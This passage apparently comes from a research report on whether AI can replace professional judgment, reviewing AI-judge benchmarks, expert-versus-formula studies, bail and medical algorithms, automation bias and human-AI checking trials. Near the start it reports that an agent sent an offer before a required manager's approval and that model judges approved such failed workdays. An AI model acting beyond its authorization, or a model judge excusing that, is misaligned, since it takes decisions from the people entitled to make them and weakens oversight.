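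The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for the Remote Labor Index. It opens both versions of a project in the relevant programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators' verdicts on older models overall, then tested it on two newer models.

| Models | Automation rate according to people | According to the automated judge |
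|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the newer models' success by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because grading requires the same skills as doing the work. For example, a judge has to open GPT-5.5's 3D model and look at its geometry to discover that the bathroom picture didn't come from it, and current agents are poor at operating 3D modeling software.

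CoworkerBench suggests another reason, because its judges had only text to read. Five of the models that took the test read 446 completed workdays and judged whether the agent had handled each day well, without seeing the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed.

Sometimes the models noticed a mistake and accepted it. More often their explanation didn't mention it, or described the action approvingly. The five models read the two failed days at the television station a total of 30 times and approved them every time. Claude Fable 5.2 noted that the offer had gone out before the sales manager answered, but thought the slot was "hers to schedule".

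The check was justified in this case because the contract required the sales manager's approval. Across the whole test, a separate team of reviewers rated the checks as fair 501 times out of 562. People could reasonably dispute some of the checks, but not enough of them to explain why most failed days looked fine to four of the five models.

A language model judged well when it was given the checks. For its official scores, CoworkerBench used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which received each check along with what to accept and reject. Its verdict on whether a day passed matched the agreed view of two human reviewers in 94.7% of 150 runs, and it was too lenient in the rest. In WorkWorlds, an automated grader that also had specific criteria agreed with experts on 93.8% of the verdicts they rechecked.

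The models could usually tell whether an agent had met a requirement once a person had written it down. They were much worse at identifying the important requirements themselves, which is part of what an experienced supervisor does. An automated reviewer can still be useful without this ability. In the Remote Labor Index, the agent that criticized drafts improved the final work, even though the judge couldn't reliably tell whether a client would accept the result.

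## Studies of tacit knowledge and of facts missing from the file

People who doubt that AI can replace professionals often say that professionals have "tacit knowledge" that no test captures. They tend to use the phrase for two different things. Tacit knowledge proper is what a practitioner knows how to do but can't fully put into words. Private information is facts about a case that someone could have put in the record but didn't. A family doctor who sees at a glance that a patient is seriously ill is using tacit knowledge. If the doctor also knows that the patient's husband died last month, that is private information, and one sentence in the file would pass it on to a colleague or a machine.

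An AI model that lacks tacit knowledge may need more examples to learn from. But if it lacks a fact that isn't in the file, someone has to provide that fact, however skilled the model is.

### Polanyi, Hayek and Autor

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", giving the example of people who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how they keep their balance. His 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* made the idea famous in the form "we can know more than we can tell". *Personal Knowledge* (1958) has an example closer to professional work, in which a medical student listens to a specialist discussing chest X-rays and at first sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches. After weeks of looking at X-rays while experts discuss them, the student begins to see the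 scars and signs of disease, though nobody has given them a rule for finding these.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the ground that much useful knowledge is private information about "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. The shipper could easily tell a planner which ships these are, but thousands of people hold such facts, and the facts go out of date within days. Hayek concluded that almost everyone has some useful knowledge that others lack, but that society benefits from it only if that person makes the decisions that depend on it or helps to make them.

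David Autor brought Polanyi into the debate about automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). His earlier work with Levy and Murnane had found that computers took over tasks whose rules people could write down. Many other tasks, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph, had no written rules because, as Polanyi had explained, people perform them without knowing how. Autor expected engineers to get around this by simplifying the machine's surroundings, as factories do for robots, or by having machines infer the rules from examples. He was cautious about how far the second approach would go, and for work done with words and images he turned out to be too cautious.

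### Simple formulas against experts

Long before machine learning, psychologists had evidence that experts' extra knowledge helped them less than they believed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical method. The studies covered questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would recover. The statistical method did as well or better every time, even though many of the equations were far from optimal.

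Such a formula can be simple. In a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg's formula added three of the test's scores, subtracted two others, and classified the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. It was right in 70% of cases. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

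In Goldberg's study, the clinicians and the formula used the same test results, so it can't show whether private information helps experts. In other studies, the experts had more information than the formula. In the 1940s, for example, university counselors interviewed new students and saw their test results and personal records, yet predicted the students' grades no better than a clerk who combined two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score.

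*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported that formulas almost always matched or beat experts in nearly 100 comparisons. The fullest review, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), statistically combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In most of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. How much experience the experts had made no clear difference, and they did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview.

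The last result counts against the idea that professionals get their advantage from meeting the client. An interview supplies facts, but it also leaves vivid impressions, and people tend to give these too much weight. Extra information seldom helped the experts enough to change the result. However, Grove and colleagues also noticed that the experts had more data than the formula in seven of the eight studies that clearly favored the experts.

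The formulas also depended on experts, which the scores can hide. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each slide and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict survival. The pathologists could see things on the slides that mattered, which no machine could do in 1972, but they were bad at combining what they saw into an overall rating.

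These studies are therefore strong evidence against one kind of expert skill, weighing known information to predict a specified outcome. Someone still had to choose what to predict and which features to rate, and the studies don't test whether a formula could have made those choices.

### The broken leg

Meehl saw that a formula could also go wrong, and gave an example that researchers still use. Suppose an equation puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight at 90%. Then the professor's doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick to the equation. It has no term for broken legs because such accidents are rare, and none occurred among the few hundred people whose records were used to build it.

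So an expert who follows the formula except when a leg is broken should beat the formula. But Dawes and colleagues found that experts who are free to override a formula identify too many exceptions. It is easy to underestimate how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose the formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and 20 of its 200 mistakes are true broken legs.

| What the expert does | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
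|---|---|
| Follows the formula every time | 800 |
| Overrides it only in the 20 true exceptions | 820 |
| Overrides it in those 20 and in 80 ordinary cases that look exceptional | about 770 |

In the bottom row, the formula was right in about 65 of the 80 ordinary cases, so reversing it makes about 65 correct predictions wrong and corrects only about 15. Despite knowing about every broken leg, the expert does worse than someone who knows about none. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the formula helps only if the expert is right more than half the time, and here the expert is right in 35 cases out of 100.

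Almost every client or patient is unusual in some way, so experts can easily find a reason to depart from a formula. They also rarely learn whether they were right to do so. A parole board that keeps someone in prison despite a formula's prediction of good behavior will never find out whether the prediction was right.

The broken-leg example applies differently to language models. Meehl's equation couldn't use the broken leg even if someone reported it, because it had no variable for it. A language model can infer that someone in a plaster cast will probably stay at home, even if it has never met that exact combination of facts before. It would miss the exception mainly when the file doesn't mention the leg. These older studies can't show whether language models also see too many exceptions.

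### Judges, bail and outcomes nobody sees

Economists have tried to measure whether the facts that professionals have and machines lack improve real decisions. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. These decisions are good ones to study because the judge sees the defendant, the lawyers and any relatives who come to court, as well as the file.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm on each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age to predict who would fail to return to court, the risk New York law told judges to consider. They then asked what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

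*The Selective Labels Problem* describes the obstacle. We observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, so earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are in the data. The problem is worse when judges know things that aren't in the data. Suppose judges release young men with long records only when an employer comes to court to vouch for them, and most of these men return for trial. An algorithm trained on the records, without the information about employers, would rate young men with long records as safe and release even those nobody vouched for.

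Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using differences between judges. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. With made-up numbers, the method works as follows:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100.
2. The outcomes of all 90 people released by the lenient judge are in the records. Of these, 14 missed their court date.
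3. The algorithm ranks the 90 by risk and "jails" the ten it considers riskiest, leaving 80.
4. If five of those ten were among the people who missed court, nine remain. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 missed court, the algorithm has chosen better at the same rate of release.

The method doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved, but it can test only whether an algorithm should jail more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that these defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records, and then check how far the result changed if they behaved worse.

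On these assumptions, the algorithm could cut missed appearances by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without more missed appearances. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data. One of them, Mullainathan, wrote in a later paper with a colleague that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

The most direct test of whether judges use private information well relied on a different algorithm, trained to predict judges' decisions from the file alone. If the real judges had made good use of what they noticed in the courtroom, they should have done better than this imitation, but they did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal, meaning that whatever influenced them beyond the file was misleading on average.

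That reflects poorly on the judges as forecasters, but a judge might have aims other than getting people to come back to court. A judge who releases a risky defendant because three children depend on the defendant's wages hasn't made a prediction error. The researchers list "specifying the scope of payoff functions" as one of the steps required before using such an algorithm. The algorithm still did better when they checked several other aims, including avoiding violent crime and racial disparities, but no one can check every aim a judge might have.

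### Tests for heart attacks

Emergency doctors make a similar decision about patients who may be having a heart attack. Testing for a blocked artery is expensive and carries some risk, but skipping the test can be fatal. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm on hospital records to predict which patients' tests would find a blockage, and compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions about whom to test.

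Results were on record for the patients doctors had tested. Many patients with a low predicted risk had been tested without benefit. An early version of the study, based on a national sample, estimated that about 53% of the expensive tests were wasted.

Untested patients have no test result to check the algorithm's estimate against. A high estimate could be wrong, because the doctor may have seen a heart tracing or heard something in the patient's account that ruled out a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to these patients next. Many of those with a high predicted risk had serious heart trouble or died within weeks, often enough that standard medical guidelines would have recommended a test. If the doctors had private reasons for not testing these patients, those reasons were often poor.

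Some of these patients might have been too frail for treatment, which would have made a test pointless however high their risk. To check, the researchers compared patients who arrived on different shifts, since doctors test more on some shifts than on others and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better afterward, while low-risk patients gained nothing noticeable. This is much stronger evidence of error than a disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm, because it shows that more tests would have helped the people the algorithm picked out.

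The doctors seemed to think about risk too simply and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Meehl had found the same weakness in his reviews, but these doctors were specialists who could examine the patient in person.

### Professionals who do know something extra

Professionals may still have useful private information. The averages combine good and bad uses of it, and two studies separate the good uses from the bad.

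In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better. They seemed to rely more on relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to striking events. So useful information that the algorithm lacked was available in those courtrooms, but most judges either missed it or lost its benefit by also overriding for bad reasons.

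In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur and colleagues devised a test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks, which doesn't require the experts to be more accurate overall. They applied it to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut, pairing patients who looked the same to a standard scoring tool. If doctors know nothing beyond what the tool uses, which patient in a pair they admit and which they send home is a matter of chance, and swapping the two decisions should make them no less accurate on average. Swapping made the decisions less accurate more often than chance would explain, so the doctors were using information the tool lacked, even though the tool was arguably more accurate than they were across all patients.

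An employer who saw only the accuracy scores might replace the doctors with the tool and lose the information the doctors had noticed. But the tool uses only a handful of measurements, so that information may have been elsewhere in the patient's record. If so, a language model that reads the whole record would have it too. To show that the doctors knew facts missing from the record, researchers would have to repeat the test with a model that had read all of it.

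### How AI can absorb skill that nobody wrote down

Machines that learn from examples seem able to acquire skill that people can't express, which suggests that such skill isn't what keeps them from replacing professional judgment. The best-known evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2023, revised in 2025), studied about 5,000 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

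The assistant read each chat in real time and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, with data on how well each had gone and whether the agent was a top performer. It learned patterns associated with success, such as how to calm an annoyed customer or what to ask first, without anyone asking the best agents to explain what they did.

Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved by about a third, while the best agents gained little speed and may have given slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Weaker agents also began to word their messages more like the best agents did.

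The study has some evidence that the tool did more than save typing or look things up in the manual. When the software broke down for a while, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before it arrived, which suggests they had learned from it. The largest gains came on moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom met but for which the system had enough examples to learn from.

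The setting was unusually favorable to the AI. In a chat, nearly everything the agent knows about the customer's problem is in the text, so the AI had the same inputs as the person it was learning from. It was also soon clear whether the problem had been solved, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home, or a lawyer who advises against a lawsuit, may never get such a clear result. The agents still decided what to send, so the study shows that a machine can pass on experts' skill, but not how well it would have done alone.

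### Models without the facts

In recent tests of language models, such as WorkWorlds and the shortened GDPval requests, researchers varied the facts a model received while keeping its skill the same.

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) describes a larger experiment on missing facts, in which 1,298 people in the UK read a medical scenario and were asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult one of three language models, and others used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without a model.

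The models' medical knowledge was the same in both conditions. In the transcripts, people often left out important symptoms that a good doctor would have asked about, sometimes because they didn't know which ones were important. These omissions explain only part of the drop, because some people also ignored or misunderstood a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking questions.

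A model can also do worse when it gets all the facts gradually instead of at once. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Performance across 15 models was 39% lower on average than with the complete instructions. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, so splitting the text hadn't removed much information. The models tended to guess at what was missing, commit to an early answer and fail to revise it when more facts arrived.

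That failure is one of judgment, since the model should have waited or asked. It is more like the doctors' errors than a gap in the file. Better training could correct it, but couldn't supply a fact that nobody gave the model.

### What is left of the argument

There is now strong evidence that machines can acquire skills that people can't put into words, at least for work done in text and images. A model learned much of what made customer support agents good from their chats, though the agents couldn't have written all of it down. These studies provide little evidence about manual skills, such as a surgeon's or a physiotherapist's, where examples are harder to record.

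Hayek's part of the argument has held up better. A model can't use a fact that never reaches it, and some of the most useful facts a professional knows concern one client's situation this week. But employers can weaken this barrier by changing what gets recorded. A clinic that records and transcribes its consultations puts into the file much of what only the doctor used to know. Some facts will still go unrecorded, either because people share them on condition that nobody writes them down, as clients do with lawyers, or because recording everything costs more than it is worth. Professionals can also misuse the facts they have. Most of the judges who overrode the algorithm would have done better to ignore what they had seen.

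Missing feedback is a problem for both professionals and machines. For example, neither a judge nor an algorithm trained on the judge's cases learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009), who had long disagreed about experts, agreed that people develop reliable intuition only where the setting is regular enough to learn and they find out whether they were right. Where feedback is poor, a professional's long experience and a machine's good score on past cases are therefore both weak evidence that one is better than the other.

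## Trials of professionals and AI checking each other's work

A professional who predicts no better than a machine may still be worth having if they catch the machine's mistakes. Error interception means catching a mistake, one's own or another's, before it does harm. A test that scores each worker's own output can't measure how well they check other people's work, because catching a colleague's mistake improves only the colleague's result.

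### Drug errors in hospitals

*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) investigated drug errors over six months in 11 units of two Boston hospitals. It counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have, and found 334. Of these, 130 occurred when doctors ordered drugs. A typical error was ordering a gram of a sedative instead of a milligram. Nurses caught 55 of the 130 and pharmacists caught eight, so nearly half never reached the patient.

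Nurses caught about 78 errors across all stages, from the order to the bedside, and made 126 errors themselves when giving drugs. A machine that made half as many errors giving drugs would easily beat the nurses on a test of that task. But if it never flagged a problem with an order, it would prevent about 63 errors and let about 78 through, so more mistakes would reach patients.

The chance of catching a mistake also depends on where it happens. Only 2% of errors in giving drugs were caught, because nobody came after the nurse to check. A companion paper by Bates and colleagues, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reports that 48% of ordering errors were caught and none of the errors in giving drugs were.

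The true rates were probably lower, because the researchers learned of errors from staff reports and daily reviews of patients' records, which were more likely to reveal a mistake that a nurse had caught than one that nobody had noticed. The nurses also missed errors that the records should have revealed. They stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients. Software can compare an order with a list of allergies, and Leape and colleagues recommended better information systems for this kind of problem. The study therefore shows that intercepting errors was a large part of a nurse's job, but it doesn't show that only a nurse could do it.

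### Two readers and one better machine

Suppose two radiologists read every scan, each misses 10% of cancers, and the patient gets further tests if either sees something. If their misses are independent, both miss the same cancer 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. An AI that misses 5% of cancers beats either radiologist alone, but if the hospital replaces both with it, the share of missed cancers rises from 1% to 5%.

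This example favors replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI, because the AI and one radiologist would miss 0.5%, half as many as the two radiologists.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a tumor hidden behind dense tissue is hard for everyone to see. If two readers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of cancers, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and, for two equally good readers, 1 when they always miss the same cancers.

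| Who reads the scan | Missed per 1,000 cancers if ρ = 0 | Missed per 1,000 cancers if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 100 | 100 |
| AI alone | 50 | 50 |
| Two radiologists | 10 | 55 |
| AI and one radiologist | 5 | 38 |

When the correlation between the two radiologists' misses exceeds about 0.44, the AI alone does better than both of them together. Measuring this correlation requires recording which cases each radiologist misses, because their individual scores only show how many.

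The sum changes again if the second reader knows the first reader's verdict, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a radiologist accepts half of the AI's "all clear" verdicts without a proper look, they catch 45% of the AI's misses instead of 90%. The pair then misses 2.75% of cancers even if their blind spots don't overlap.

A second reader also adds false alarms. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and each radiologist wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, a second radiologist finds about five more cancers but raises the number of healthy women called back from about 500 to about 970. Radiologists can reduce this number by discussing the scans they disagree on, but each discussion takes time, and one radiologist may talk the other out of a correct suspicion.

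### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

Hospitals usually show the AI's answer to a professional, who then makes the decision. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image, and sometimes also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the image.

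The researchers compared each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Showing participants the AI's predictions moved their answers toward the AI's but didn't make those answers more accurate on average. Showing them the clinical history, however, reduced their average deviation from the experts by 4%.

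The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Extra information shouldn't make a perfectly rational radiologist worse on average, so the researchers looked for errors in how radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

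They modeled a radiologist's final belief as

final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds),

where log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that separate pieces of evidence add up. Ideal reasoning has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the version that fit best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both opinions came from the same image.

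To illustrate the second error, suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The same shadow raises the AI's output. If the radiologist treated that output as fresh evidence, it would triple the odds and raise the estimate to 75%. But if the AI has added little beyond the shadow, the right estimate may be 55%. Counting the shadow twice can turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its help.

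Agarwal and colleagues estimated that an ideal combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone, so the radiologists did have something to add. But because they combined the two opinions badly, the best practical arrangement was to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction.

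The AI dates from 2019 and had no access to the history. A newer model could read it too, but the researchers note that privacy rules and practical obstacles make such records hard to obtain for training.

### Doctors with a chatbot

A better-known trial found the same problem with a language model. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each one, and their proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in.

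Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it gained almost nothing from a tool that performed better than they did.

The trial didn't establish why. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists several proposed explanations, including poor prompts, doctors' attachment to a first guess, and their dismissal of correct suggestions that contradicted them. The researchers had refined their own prompt beforehand, while each doctor had to improvise. Clinicians had also summarized the cases, so GPT-4 didn't have to interview patients.

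Later trials were more favorable to doctors using AI. In the same team's *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored about six and a half points higher than those without. The gain was much larger in a trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan, run by researchers at LUMS, a university in Lahore. The university reports average scores of 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources.

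These trials show that AI can help doctors. To show that doctors also improve on the AI's answers, a trial has to find that the pair does better than the AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone. If students can improve on a model's answers, the failure in the GPT-4 trial isn't inevitable.

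In September 2026, news reports described diagnostic software that saved doctors time without making them more accurate. The reports were based on the ALLIANCE trial (Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), in which 82 doctors at seven hospitals in Germany and Norway worked through three written cases of rheumatic disease. The doctors first answered without help. Then half consulted Prof. Valmed, a language model system with European approval for medical use, and the others used their normal sources.

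The doctors' accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. Those with the software needed 94 seconds per case, and the others needed 206. Reaching similar accuracy in less than half the time could reduce the hours of work a hospital needs, even if no doctor becomes better at diagnosis.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the software alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as doctors who used it, so adding a doctor made no measurable difference. Those doctors were on average 57% confident in their answers. The trial had only three cases, all difficult, and about three quarters of the doctors weren't rheumatologists, so it is weak evidence about specialists. It does suggest that many doctors adopted the software's answers instead of checking them.

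### When the advice is wrong

To measure automation bias directly, researchers have to give people wrong advice on purpose. Qazi and colleagues did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

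Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The share of cases in which the doctor's first choice was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases contained no planted error. After statistical adjustment, the gap in first-choice accuracy across all cases was 18 points. If the doctors did equally well on the unaltered cases, the gap on the cases with planted errors would be about 37 points.

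The trial measures how easily doctors are misled, not how much harm ChatGPT does, since a good model isn't seriously wrong in half of its cases. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

Experience gives professionals some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI's rating. When that rating was wrong, the least experienced group rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. Even the most experienced radiologists were therefore wrong more than half the time in the cases where a hospital would rely on them to catch the error.

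These doctors trusted the AI too much, while the radiologists in the chest X-ray study gave it too little weight. The results are compatible, because a fluent written diagnosis may persuade people more than a bare probability does, and because individuals differ. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, and others accepted nearly all.

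The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. The rate of agreement doesn't show which explanation is correct. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is only a rough measure of missed clots because many other things affect it.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

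Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended on who was stronger. Where people beat the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI beat people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

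| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that whether people know when to overrule the AI depends on how good they are at the task.

Like an expert who sees too many broken legs, a reviewer can do more harm than good, and the risk grows as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but also changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones. The review helps only if

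*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 3% of the right answers.

| AI alone, correct per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 40 | 27 | 913 |
| 950 | 20 | about 29 | about 942 |
| 980 | 8 | about 29 | about 959 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but stops being useful once the AI's error rate falls below about 7%. As systems such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO outperform generalists working alone, more reviewers could reach the point where their checking no longer helps.

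The calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, so a reviewer who mostly prevents the most harmful ones can be worth having even if they spoil more answers than they correct. The reviewer might also be allowed only to raise concerns, like the second radiologist in the earlier example, and not to dismiss the AI's.

Vaccaro and colleagues' average has limits too. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. Most tasks involved choosing between fixed options. On tasks that meant creating something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, though the gain could have been due to chance.

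People may also have had too little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzed the same studies and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs tended to do better when people received this feedback. This comparison is between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result.

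This evidence seriously weakens the idea that professionals will keep their jobs as supervisors of AI. If the AI is stronger and the professional makes the same mistakes, misses its errors or overrules it for bad reasons, an employer can drop the check without making the work worse. Checking protects a job only where the professional's errors differ from the AI's and the professional can use that difference to correct it. Being a professional doesn't guarantee either condition, though a radiologist who knows something the image doesn't show may meet both.

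### Giving AI part of the checking

Employers can also change how the check works instead of keeping or dropping it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, compared this practice with a system in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

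Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. That comes to about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, so for most women the AI in effect replaced the second radiologist.

Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused trouble. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include many of the cancers that screening missed, with or without AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cases).

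This 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening is no more than 20% worse, and it did. The share of cancers that screening caught also rose, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms.

MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace many second readings. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if AI replaced the first reading too. Its design resembles the last row of the two-reader table, not the row in which the AI works alone.

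AI can also check the professional's work. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician may be about to make a serious mistake. The clinician still decides what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

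In this design, the AI alerts the clinician mainly when something looks wrong, so the clinician forms an opinion first and doesn't have to monitor a machine that is nearly always right. But the reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterward. OpenAI also helped run the study, which tested its own technology.

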